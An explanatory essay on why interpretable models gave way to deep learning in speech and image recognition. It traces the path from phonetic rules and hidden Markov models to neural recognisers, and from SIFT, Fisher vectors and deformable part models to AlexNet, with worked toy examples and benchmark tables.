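# Why interpretable machine learning methods lost ground to deep learning in scientific domains

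## What interpretable models are and what it means for them to lose ground

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose computation a person can follow because its parts stand for things the person understands. For decades, scientists used models of roughly this kind to predict speech, images, the activity of molecules and the shapes of proteins, building them from rules, physical terms and measurements that an expert could name. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to learn their own features from data, has since displaced many of these models. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of this change, dates it from 2013 because the neural network AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on a well-known image-recognition task in December 2012. The change went further in some fields than in others. Comparing fields requires care because people use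 the word "interpretable" for quite different things.

### Fitting, testing and reading a model

A predictive model takes inputs and estimates an output. To build one, a researcher collects training data, which are past cases where both the inputs and the output are known, and adjusts the model until its estimates are close to the known outputs. A flexible enough model can reproduce the training data and still fail on new cases, so the researcher judges it by its errors on a test set of cases kept out of training.

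In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a project of this sort from the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The data covered seven years and more than 450 weather variables. Breiman used the first five years for training and the last two for testing. The project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

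That model was a large linear one. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. A toy version of the ozone forecast, with invented weights, might use today's ozone (in parts per billion), the temperature (in degrees Celsius) and the wind speed (in metres per second):

forecast = 0.6 × ozone + 2 × temperature − 3 × wind

With ozone at 80, a temperature of 30 and a wind of 4, the forecast is 48 + 60 − 12 = 96. Anyone can see that each extra metre per second of wind lowers the forecast by 3, whatever the other inputs are. Someone who knows about smog can also check the sign of the wind term. Wind disperses pollution, so a plus sign there would be a reason to look for a mistake in the data.

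A neural network places intermediate quantities between the inputs and the output. Here is a tiny one with two layers, again with invented numbers:

A = max(0, 0.5 × ozone + temperature − 2 × wind − 20)

B = max(0, −0.5 × ozone + temperature + 3 × wind − 10)

forecast = 2 × A + 2 × B + 12

The "max" means that a negative result counts as zero. On the same day, A is 42, B is −8 and so counts as zero, and the forecast is again 96. An extra metre per second of wind now lowers the forecast by 4. But if the weather is the same and today's ozone is only 40, B rises above zero, and the same extra wind *raises* the forecast by 2. The network therefore has no single number for the effect of wind. A and B don't stand for anything either. In a real network, a training program would have set all eleven numbers to reduce the error. A reader could interpret A as representing, perhaps, hot, still days,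 but nothing in the training makes that interpretation true.

A patient person can do the arithmetic with eleven numbers, but networks in actual use are far larger. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give the example of ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers. They attribute the success of such networks to depth, because each layer combines the previous layer's features into more abstract ones, which no expert has to design. Retraining a network can also produce a different solution, which makes the result harder to interpret. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, starting from different random weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

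A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, usually about one input at a time, that ends in a prediction. Breiman built one from Colorado court records to find out why criminal cases took so long, and explained it to the state's judges. One branch singled out a district with longer delays. Afterwards, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Some trees are small enough to use without a computer. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) cites START, a chart that ambulance crews memorise and apply in seconds to sort the most serious emergency cases.

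### Four things that people call interpretable

Explicit rules are the oldest kind of interpretable model in artificial intelligence. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as IF/THEN statements. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood diseases, as an early success, and quotes a typical rule linking excess bilirubin to high pallor. A doctor can read such a rule, dispute it and change it without changing the others.

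A model can also be readable because it follows a physical mechanism. Its terms are forces, energies or reaction rates, which are defined by a theory that exists independently of the model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, include the laws of physics among the constraints that can make a model easier to understand, and argue that the right constraints vary by domain.

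In a third type of model, the readable part is a set of weights on named features. A feature is a measurement of the input, and a hand-designed feature is one that an expert chose, such as the direction of an edge in an image. The toy ozone formula is a model of this type, and so is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The American credit-scoring company FICO has trained its models with logistic regression and named interpretability as a reason.

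Finally, a pipeline is interpretable when its stages have known jobs. Manning (2026), in *History of Natural Language Processing*, describes the classic design for finding the meaning of a sentence: split it into words, parse the words into a tree, look up what each word means, then combine the meanings up the tree. When the answer is wrong, an engineer can inspect each output to find the stage that failed. This can remain possible even when the stages themselves are quite opaque. If a neural network does the parsing and the other stages stay the same, the result is a hybrid system, and the engineer can still check the tree.

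A distinction due to Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cuts across all four. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The START chart is both. A linear model with 450 weather variables is at best decomposable, and the same goes for a long physical simulation, which nobody could run by hand although every term in it means something. The eleven-number network is the odd case, simulatable and yet made of parts without meaning. (Lipton also considers whether people understand the training procedure. For linear models they can prove that it arrives at a unique solution; for deep networks they have no such guarantee.)

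Lipton denies that linear models and trees are inherently readable. Nobody can follow a long enough list of rules, and weights can mislead. In one of his examples, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Breiman had earlier made a related point about choosing variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of 30. Typically, many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the best, yet each gives a different account of which variables matter. Lipton adds that to perform nearly as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs features so heavily engineered that it is no longer decomposable, which leaves it little real advantage in readability.

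Other models get an explanation only after training, from a separate method. For an image classifier, this post-hoc explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Another technique trains a second model to describe the first one's behaviour in words that match human explanations, and these descriptions may be plausible without being faithful. Researchers can sometimes understand a trained network by examining it directly. Bau recalls that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues examined the weights of a small network trained to recognise symmetric rows of pixels, and found a correct method that they could understand. A post-hoc explanation may be useful, but it doesn't change the model's computation, so it does not make an opaque model interpretable.

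### Many fields changed twice

Many fields moved from readable models to neural networks in two steps, first from rules or theory to statistical methods, and later from statistical methods to deep learning. In language processing, Manning dates hand-built symbolic systems to 1970–1992, statistical methods to 1993–2012, and deep learning to 2013 onward. Speech recognition made both shifts first.

Manning's example of a spelling corrector shows how the first change affected readability. Someone types "versatile acress whose", and the program has to choose between "actress" and "across". It uses estimates of how often one word follows another, counted from a large body of text, rather than rules written by a linguist. These estimates favour "actress" by a factor of more than 3,000. Each estimate still has a plain meaning, but the table of them is far too big for anyone to take in.

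Dividing the history into stages simplifies it. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) calls this view tempting, and its own list of stages begins with a statistical period in the 1950s, before rule-based methods took over. The shift in language research in the 1990s was therefore partly a return to statistical methods.

The methods that deep learning competed with were often already hard to interpret. In his paper, published eleven years before AlexNet, Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He preferred random forests, which grow perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in how each one is built, and combine their votes. On a standard letter-recognition dataset, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%. Breiman gave forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. Another leading method of the time, the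 support vector machine, separates two classes with a boundary, often after adding products of the inputs as extra features. In Breiman's illustration, 30 inputs grow into about 40,000 features, which leaves too many weights for a person to read.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that draws here on work by Koch and Peterson, lists support vector machines, boosting (which builds one strong predictor out of many weak ones) and Bayesian networks among the approaches that faded quickly after the deep learning boom of around 2014. Bayesian networks can be fairly readable, since they are diagrams of probabilities linking quantities that may have names, but the other two are mostly not. A field where neural networks now win may therefore have given up its readable models ten or twenty years earlier, for a statistical method that people no longer remember as opaque.

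### Three measures of losing ground

"Losing ground" can mean ranking lower on benchmarks, making up a smaller share of research, or being used less in practice, and a model can lose ground in one of these ways but not another.

Benchmark rank is the most clear-cut measure of losing ground. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives a predictive benchmark four components: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a standard division of the data into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. By this measure, an interpretable model loses ground when an opaque one scores higher, however small the margin and whether or not anyone uses the opaque model.

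Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) provide the best evidence on share of research in *From inference to prediction*. They searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications that mentioned at least one. Linear and logistic regression have been losing share of these publications since 2016, while deep learning has grown very fast. A technique can lose share simply because others grow faster, so they also compared each technique's growth with that of the scientific literature in general. In the health and social sciences, both types of regression now grow more slowly than the literature. Even so, logistic regression is the most frequent technique over the whole period, at 11% of the publications, against 7% for "neural network" and 4% for "deep learning". The search probably undercounts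 routine tools, because a medical paper can use logistic regression without mentioning it in the abstract.

Use in practice is the hardest to measure, and the evidence is older and thinner. In Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019), a survey by a company that hosts prediction contests, linear regressions and decision trees still dominated seven years after AlexNet. JetBrains' *Data Science*, part of a developer survey with figures up to 2021, shows regression and tree-based methods still in wide use, though by then most respondents also used neural networks. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to practice in 2026, but they show that simple methods can stay in daily use for years after they drop off the leaderboards.

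Researchers disagree about whether readable models had to lose any of this ground, in a debate over the accuracy-interpretability trade-off. Breiman held that simple, interpretable models are generally not the most accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that this is not true in general, and that a model can often be readable without losing accuracy.

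## Speech recognition: from phonetic rules to neural networks

Speech recognition moved from hand-written rules to statistics in the 1980s and to deep neural networks from about 2010. Its most interpretable designs came out of a US Defense Department programme. In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell recommended that speech systems draw on many more kinds of knowledge. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) lists the six levels in the group's report: acoustic (the raw sound), parametric (measurements of the sound), phonemic (speech sounds), lexical (words), sentence, and semantic (meaning). The department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), then funded several groups to build such systems. It wanted a system by 1976 that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning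 wrong less than 10% of the time.

### Hearsay and Harpy

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built two of these systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs, each built for one kind of analysis, that shared guesses through a common store called the blackboard. Each guess had a time span and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. A program ran when a guess of the kind it handled appeared, and a scheduler gave priority to the most promising work.

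Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, trace how the system handled one spoken query to a database of research abstracts, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One program cut the 2.25 seconds of sound into segments and rated each against 98 phone-like labels (a phone is a single speech sound). Another grouped the segments into types of syllable. A third looked up words containing those syllables, and typically proposed about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary at each position. Other programs joined words into phrases that the grammar allowed, predicted which words could come next, and checked the predictions against the sound. Late in the search, the system still held a competing phrase that began "Are Reddy and", with a rating of 78. At step 38 the system accepted the correct sentence, and a final program turned it into a database query.

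When the system got a sentence wrong, an engineer could read the blackboard to find which guess was wrong and at what level. But the guesses were often poor. The word program proposed only about 75% of the words people had spoken, so the programs above it had to recover the rest.

Harpy worked on the same task, with the same grammar and treatment of the sound, but a compiler combined the experts' knowledge beforehand, so no separate experts ran during recognition. The compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. After 13 hours of computing, it produced a single network of 15,000 nodes, each labeled with a sound. Every path from the start to the end was a legal sentence, and Harpy looked for the path that best matched the recording. It moved through the recording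 from left to right and dropped any path whose score fell too far below the best one. With this technique, called beam search, it typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

In the 1976 tests, Harpy got the meaning wrong 5% of the time. Hearsay-II got it wrong 9% or 26% of the time, depending on the grammar, and needed three times as much computation. Two other contractors' systems had error rates of 56% and 76%, on tasks with looser grammars. Harpy was the only system that clearly met ARPA's goals. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, said Harpy was more accurate because it was fast enough to consider doubtful paths for longer, had better rules for the junctures between words, and had been debugged more. Harpy's simple, thorough search had beaten Hearsay-II's complicated division of labour, and data had little to do with the result, since linguists and engineers had written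 both systems' knowledge by hand.

### The hidden Markov model

James Baker was already developing a different approach at Carnegie Mellon, based on hidden Markov processes. Leonard Baum and colleagues had worked out the mathematics in the late 1960s. According to ETHW's *First-Hand*, a history of the method, Baker read their papers at the university, applied the method to speech, and later took it to IBM. His Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, was one of the first to use hidden Markov processes for speech.

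A recogniser measures the sound in short overlapping frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds. A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states that could have produced those measurements, in the simplest case one state for each phone. From one frame to the next, the chain either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with fixed probabilities. The current state produces the frame's measurement at random from its own probability distribution. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the measurements.

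Suppose, as a toy example, that a frame can sound only "humming" or "bright", and that the word "me" has two states, M and EE. M produces a humming frame with probability 0.6 and a bright one with probability 0.4. For EE the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. Each state is as likely to repeat as to give way. The recording has three frames: humming, bright, bright. The word "me" could have produced them in two ways:

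M, EE, EE: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.096

M, M, EE: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.048

The 0.25 is the probability of the two steps between frames, each of which has probability one half. The example leaves out the probability that the word then ends, because it is the same for both paths. The total, 0.144, is P(X|W), the probability of the sound X given the word W. The model for "knee" is the same, except that its first state, N, produces a hum with probability 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.162, so the sound is slightly more probable given "knee".

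What the recogniser needs, though, is the probability of the words given the sound, P(W|X). By Bayes' rule this equals P(X|W)P(W)/P(X). Since P(X) is the same for every candidate, the decoding rule is:

choose the words W that maximise P(X|W) × P(W)

P(W) comes from a language model, such as the table of word pairs in Manning's spelling corrector. If the previous word was "help", the table might give "me" a probability of 0.02 and "knee" 0.0001. The products are 0.00288 for "me" and 0.0000162 for "knee", a ratio of almost 180 to 1.

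A training algorithm estimates these probabilities from transcribed speech, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It starts with rough values, uses them to estimate which state produced each frame, recalculates the values from those estimates, and repeats. To recognise a whole sentence, the system joins the word models into a large network and looks for the best path through it. Beam search, which Harpy had introduced, remained the usual way to find this path for decades.

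Many linguists disliked the approach because a Markov process has no memory beyond its current state, and they knew that no natural language works like that. Huang and colleagues, including Baker and Reddy, reply that the model is an approximation and makes no assumption about language itself. If the past matters, the designer can encode it in additional states. For example, the sound of an "m" depends on its neighbours, so later systems used a separate model, called a triphone, for each phone with each pair of neighbours. In this way each of Newell's levels became a Markov process nested inside the next.

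A linguist could therefore still read much of such a system. The pronunciation dictionary listed the phones of each word, and anyone could correct an entry. The states had names, such as "m between p and ee", and each entry in the language model had a plain meaning. But in a real system the probabilities of the sounds covered dozens of measurements at once, and nobody could look at them and recognize an "m".

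### The contests of 1987 and 1988

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes two contests that decided between rule-based and statistical speech recognition. In 1987 DARPA, which had begun to tie funding to test scores, tested a rule-based system from Reddy's team against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The Markov model won by a small margin. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the Markov model beat the rule-based approach decisively. Koch and Peterson's interviewees included John Makhoul, who had helped build BBN's entry.

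The test records of the National Bureau of Standards show a less direct comparison. Pallett reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that BBN presented results in March 1987 for a speaker-dependent system, one adjusted to each person's voice, on 100 sentences by four speakers. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a system called ANGEL. It was tested on 100 other sentences, by ten speakers, from the material for speaker-independent systems, which have the harder job of recognizing unfamiliar voices. Both laboratories also tested their systems on 90 sentences spoken live by three people. The foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March workshop, refers to that month's round of tests as a dress rehearsal.

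Carnegie Mellon's side also combined rules with probabilities. Its researchers said at the workshop that they generated their dictionary with more than 150 pronunciation rules, one of which allows the "i" in "Columbia" to shrink to a "y" sound. But the program that matched the dictionary to the recording scored its candidates with label probabilities and used a modified form of Harpy's beam search.

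By 1988 Carnegie Mellon had a hidden Markov model, SPHINX, built by the graduate student Kai-Fu Lee and others in Reddy's group. That April it reported results on 150 sentences drawn from the 1987 test material. In June the Bureau specified, for the first time, a single test set for both speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems, with 300 sentences by 12 speakers. The two systems compared in 1987 had mostly faced different sentences and conditions, so the narrow win that year is weak evidence. Koch and Peterson's larger point, that statistical methods won, is better supported. The strongest evidence for it is that the best-known rule-based laboratory changed its method within about a year.

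*The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reports that SPHINX recognised 96% of words correctly on a 997-word task with a grammar to restrict the choices, and 82% without one. SPHINX used plenty of both computation and human knowledge, although the computer scientist Rich Sutton later cited the history of speech recognition as a case of computation beating human knowledge. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* explains how Lee, Hon and Reddy added knowledge about speech to the Markov models, including how long words last and how neighbouring sounds run together. Such knowledge now determined the structure of a model whose parameters came from data.

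### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

For the next twenty years, most recognisers used Gaussian mixtures to calculate how well a frame of sound fitted each state. A Gaussian is a bell curve or, with several measurements, a cloud that is densest around a typical value. One cloud can't cover all the ways people pronounce an "m", so a mixture adds up several, each with its own centre, width and weight. A frame near the middle of a heavily weighted cloud gets a high probability.

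These mixtures were easy to train and hard to beat, but they had two main weaknesses. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, illustrate the first with points on the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula describes the surface with a few numbers, while a mixture needs a great many clouds to cover it. They believe speech is similar, since a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things. The second weakness is that the usual kind of cloud, which requires less computation, assumes the measurements are unrelated. Neighbouring frames are closely related, so using several at once improved mixtures little. Engineers also had to convert the sound into measurements specially designed to be roughly independent.

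A neural network has neither problem. It can take a window of perhaps eleven frames and estimate the probability of every state for the middle frame. Researchers had tried this around 1990 with a single hidden layer (units like A and B in the toy ozone network), but the gains were too small for networks to replace the mixtures. By 2012, four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, had made this work with many layers. Their joint paper compares networks with mixtures on five large tasks. The figures are percentages of words wrong, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences wrong.

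| Task | Hours of training speech | Hidden layers in the network | Error with mixtures | Error with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 7 of 2,048 units | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 5 of 2,048 units | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 4 of 2,560 units | 16.0 (with more speech) | 12.3 |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 4 of 1,000 to 2,000 units | 52.3 | 47.6 |
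| English broadcast news | 50 | 6 of 1,024 units | 18.8 | 17.5 |

The Switchboard result drew the most attention. Trained on 309 hours of speech, the network roughly matched the 18.6% error rate of an older system that had trained on 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker and combined several passes over the recording.

The Switchboard experiments also show where the gain came from. A network with one hidden layer and a single frame of input had an error of 29.4%, worse than the mixtures. Adding five frames on each side reduced the error to 25.7%. Using seven layers, with the same total number of weights, reduced it to 19.6%, so depth contributed more than the wider window. Smaller refinements accounted for the rest of the gain. Pretraining, an initial stage in which the network learns to model the sound without labels, had attracted much of the early interest, but it reduced the error on this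 task by less than one percentage point.

On broadcast news the improvement was only 1.3 points, probably in part because IBM's baseline mixtures already used features adapted to each speaker, while the Switchboard mixtures in the comparison did not. IBM also tried keeping the mixtures and using a deep network only to supply their inputs, which gave the same 17.5%. In that case the benefit came from the features the network had learned and did not require replacing the mixtures.

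Replacing Gaussian mixtures with a neural network sacrificed little readability, because nobody could read the mixtures either. The Switchboard mixtures had 9,304 states with 40 Gaussians each, or 29.4 million parameters. The network that replaced them had 45.1 million weights. Researchers then removed the smallest weights, leaving 15.2 million, and the error didn't rise.

These early neural recognisers were hybrid systems, because the rest of the recogniser stayed as it was. The Markov decoder still searched for the best path, with the same kind of dictionary and language model. Only the network's output had to be adjusted, because the decoder needed the probability of the sound given the state, and the network supplied the probability of the state given the sound. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's figure by the overall frequency of the state gives the probability the decoder needs,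 up to a factor that is the same for all states. If the network gives a state a probability of 0.3, and that state accounts for 0.1 of all frames, its score is 3. Training the networks also depended on the old mixtures, since a mixture system first had to label each frame with its state. For Huang and colleagues, the advantage of the hybrid was that engineers could keep using decades of earlier speech technology.

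Some of the expert work on features lost value. On TIMIT, a small standard test, the best networks' phone error rate fell from 22.4% to 20.7% when they received a plainer description of the sound (its energy in a series of frequency bands) instead of the specially designed measurements.

Deep networks could have supported a more readable design. Hinton and colleagues describe an experiment that trained them to detect about twenty properties of speech sounds that phoneticians define by how the mouth and throat produce them. The networks classified more than 90% of frames correctly for each property tested. A recogniser could have built its words out of these named properties. Hinton and colleagues saw promise in that approach, but the field moved towards less readable designs.

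### Removing the Markov decoder

Engineers trained the parts of a hybrid recogniser separately and had to maintain a pronunciation dictionary. An end-to-end recogniser is a single network that learns to convert sound to text. Training it is difficult because a transcript doesn't show which audio frames belong to which letter.

Alex Graves and colleagues published one solution, connectionist temporal classification, in 2006. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. With three frames, and "_" for the blank, five strings reduce to "me": mme, mee, _me, m_e and me_. If the correct transcript is "me", training raises the total probability of all five. The method sums over paths much as the hidden Markov model does, but its states are letters, and it needs no dictionary and no frame labels from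 an older system.

Another design drops the chain of states. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Another part, the decoder, produces the text piece by piece. Before each piece, it calculates how much weight to give each part of the recording, a technique known as attention. The decoder also uses the text it has already produced, so it does the job of the language model as well.

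At first, models without the hybrid's phonetic structure were less accurate. William Chan and colleagues reported in 2015 that their attention model got 14.1% of words wrong on Google's voice searches, or 10.3% with a separate language model, while the best hybrid got 8.0% wrong. By the end of 2017, Chung-Cheng Chiu and colleagues at Google had an improved version, trained on 12,500 hours of speech, that got 5.6% wrong, compared with 6.7% for the company's best conventional system.

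Later systems kept the encoder and decoder but were trained on far more data. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet. Several of the strongest open recognisers of 2025 and 2026, including NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR (2026), use a large language model as the decoder, which writes the transcript from the audio encoder's output. When speed matters more, developers often choose a lighter decoder that is closer to Graves's method.

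These designs retain little phonetic structure. They output fragments of ordinary spelling, so they have no list of phones and no pronunciation dictionary for a linguist to correct. Most still take as input the energy in a series of frequency bands spaced to match human hearing, a hand-designed feature that has outlasted nearly everything built on top of it. Researchers who probe the inner layers of such networks do find patterns that correspond to phones, but this is post-hoc explanation. People still use the older models when they want the phones themselves. Phoneticians often use the Montreal Forced Aligner, which relies on hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, to find when each sound in a recording begins and ends.

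## Image recognition: from designed features to learned ones

Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects in photographs relied on hand-designed features. That year, a neural network that learned its features from raw pixels won the field's main contest by about ten percentage points, and within two years nearly every entrant used neural networks. The field had already changed its methods once. Early researchers tried to match pictures to three-dimensional geometric models of objects (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, 2013), and later ones trained statistical models on measurements of small image patches.

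### From edge directions to a label

An image recogniser from about 2010 measured many small patches of the image, combined the measurements into one long list of numbers, and multiplied that list by weights.

The usual measurement was SIFT, which Lowe (2004) describes in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. Edges are a better guide to what a patch contains than raw brightness, which changes with the lighting. SIFT therefore divides a patch of 16 × 16 pixels into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and adds up, in each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. The 16 cells and 8 directions give 128 numbers (University of Washington, *SIFT descriptor*). A similar method called HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) computes such totals on a regular grid over the whole image, typically in cells of 8 × 8 pixels. An engineer can interpret either kind of feature.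 For instance, a large value might mean that the top left corner of the patch contains a strong horizontal edge.

A photograph has thousands of patches, but the classifier needs a list of numbers of fixed length. The strongest way to produce one was the Fisher vector. *Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* defines it as a description of patches by their deviation from a "universal" model. This model is a Gaussian mixture, which speech engineers also used, and it is fitted to patches from many photographs. Suppose one component of the mixture has a mean of 5 for some edge direction, and the patches of a new photograph that belong to this component average 5.3. The Fisher vector records the difference of 0.3, after some scaling. It does this for every component and every measurement, and it also records how much the spread of the patches differs from that of the component.

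With 256 clouds, and patches compressed to 64 numbers each, the list has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. Lecture slides from Inria, the French computing institute, recommend computing a separate vector for the whole image, each quarter and each of three strips, which makes eight vectors and 262,144 entries in total.

The last step was a linear classifier for each class of object, with one weight per entry. For 1,000 classes, that comes to 262 million weights. Each has a definition, but it is something like "the spread of the 17th compressed edge measurement around the 203rd cloud, in the bottom strip". In Lipton's terms, such a model is barely decomposable and certainly not simulatable. The designers understood why they had built each stage, but that did not mean they could follow a prediction.

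### The deformable part model

The deformable part model was a strong method of the period and much easier to interpret. Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan introduced it in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*. It was built for detection, where a program must draw a box around each object as well as name it. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest with 20 classes such as people, bottles and bicycles. The model doubled the best 2006 score for detecting people and beat the best 2007 results in ten classes.

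The model has a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, and several finer templates for its parts. Each filter is a grid of weights on HOG features, and its score at any position is the sum of the weights times the features underneath. Every part has an ideal position relative to the root, and an imaginary spring holds it there. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues give the scoring formula in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*. In slightly simplified notation it is:

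score = F₀·φ(p₀) + Σᵢ [Fᵢ·φ(pᵢ) − dᵢ·(dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dxᵢ², dyᵢ²)] + b

Here F₀ is the root filter, Fᵢ is the filter for part i, and φ(p) stands for the HOG features at position p. The numbers dxᵢ and dyᵢ measure how far the part has moved from its ideal position, the four weights in dᵢ set the stiffness of the spring, and b is a constant. For each position of the root, the program places each part where its match minus its penalty is highest.

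Take an invented person detector with two parts, a head and a right shoulder. Let dᵢ be (0, 0, 1, 1), so that the penalty is the squared distance, let b be −7.5, and let the program report a person when the score exceeds zero. At some position the root filter scores 4. The shoulder filter scores 2 at its ideal position and nothing nearby is better. The head has three candidate positions:

| Position of the head | Filter score | Penalty | Net |
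|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal position | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One cell higher | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One cell higher, two to the right | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The program puts the head one cell higher, and the total is 4 + 2 + 2 − 7.5 = 0.5, so it reports a person. A rigid template would have kept the head in its ideal position, scored −0.5 and missed a person standing up straight.

Anyone can inspect such a detection, because the program can display where it put each part, how well the part matched and how large the penalty was for its displacement. A model can combine several of these templates to cover objects that look very different from different sides, and it uses whichever scores highest. Felzenszwalb and colleagues' bicycle model had one template for side views and one for front views, and the side-view template could bend to fit a cyclist doing a wheelie.

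The parts are less meaningful than their names suggest, however. The training images had boxes around whole objects but no labels for parts, because labelling parts is slow and often ambiguous (a sofa, for example, has no obvious set of parts). The training program started by placing eight part filters over the areas where the root filter had its strongest weights. It then alternated between finding the best position for each part in the training images and adjusting all the weights. The researchers later named two of the resulting filters "head" and "right shoulder" because the filters looked like a head and a shoulder when drawn as pictures of edge directions.

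### The ImageNet challenge

PASCAL VOC had about 20,000 images in 2010. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, had started a far larger collection, ImageNet, against the advice of colleagues who doubted that existing algorithms could benefit from it. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Li's team gathered pictures from the web and paid online workers to check the labels. By 2014 the collection held 14 million images.

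The annual challenge used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe its design in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants received new photographs without labels, submitted their predictions to a server, and learned the results when the competition closed. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five best guesses was the correct label. Allowing five guesses makes sense because each photograph had only one official label but might show several things.

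| Year | Winner of the classification task | Method | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features, linear classifiers | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 25.8 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Neural network, 8 layers | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Neural networks | 11.7 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Neural network, 22 layers | 6.7 |
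| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Neural network, up to 152 layers | 3.6 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Several neural networks combined | 3.0 |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford (SENet) | Neural network | 2.3 |

The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, used Fisher vectors and had an error of 26.2%, no better than the Xerox entry of the year before. The organisers had changed some of the classes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but progress with hand-designed features seems to have slowed before AlexNet.

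AlexNet's often-quoted error of 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017 reprint) also reports an error of 18.2% for one network and 16.4% for an average of five. Even a single network, without extra data, would have won by eight points over the Tokyo entry, which also averaged several classifiers.

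### What AlexNet inherited and what it changed

AlexNet is a convolutional network. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The part model's root filter slides over HOG features in the same way. But in a convolutional network, the outputs of one layer of filters become the input of the next, and training sets the weights in every layer. Training uses backpropagation, an algorithm that computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error.

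Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had already trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes in 1989. That network had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 digits, while AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from about 160 times as many images. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, a lack of labelled data and computing power had held deep networks back since the 1980s, and graphics processors supplied the computing power.

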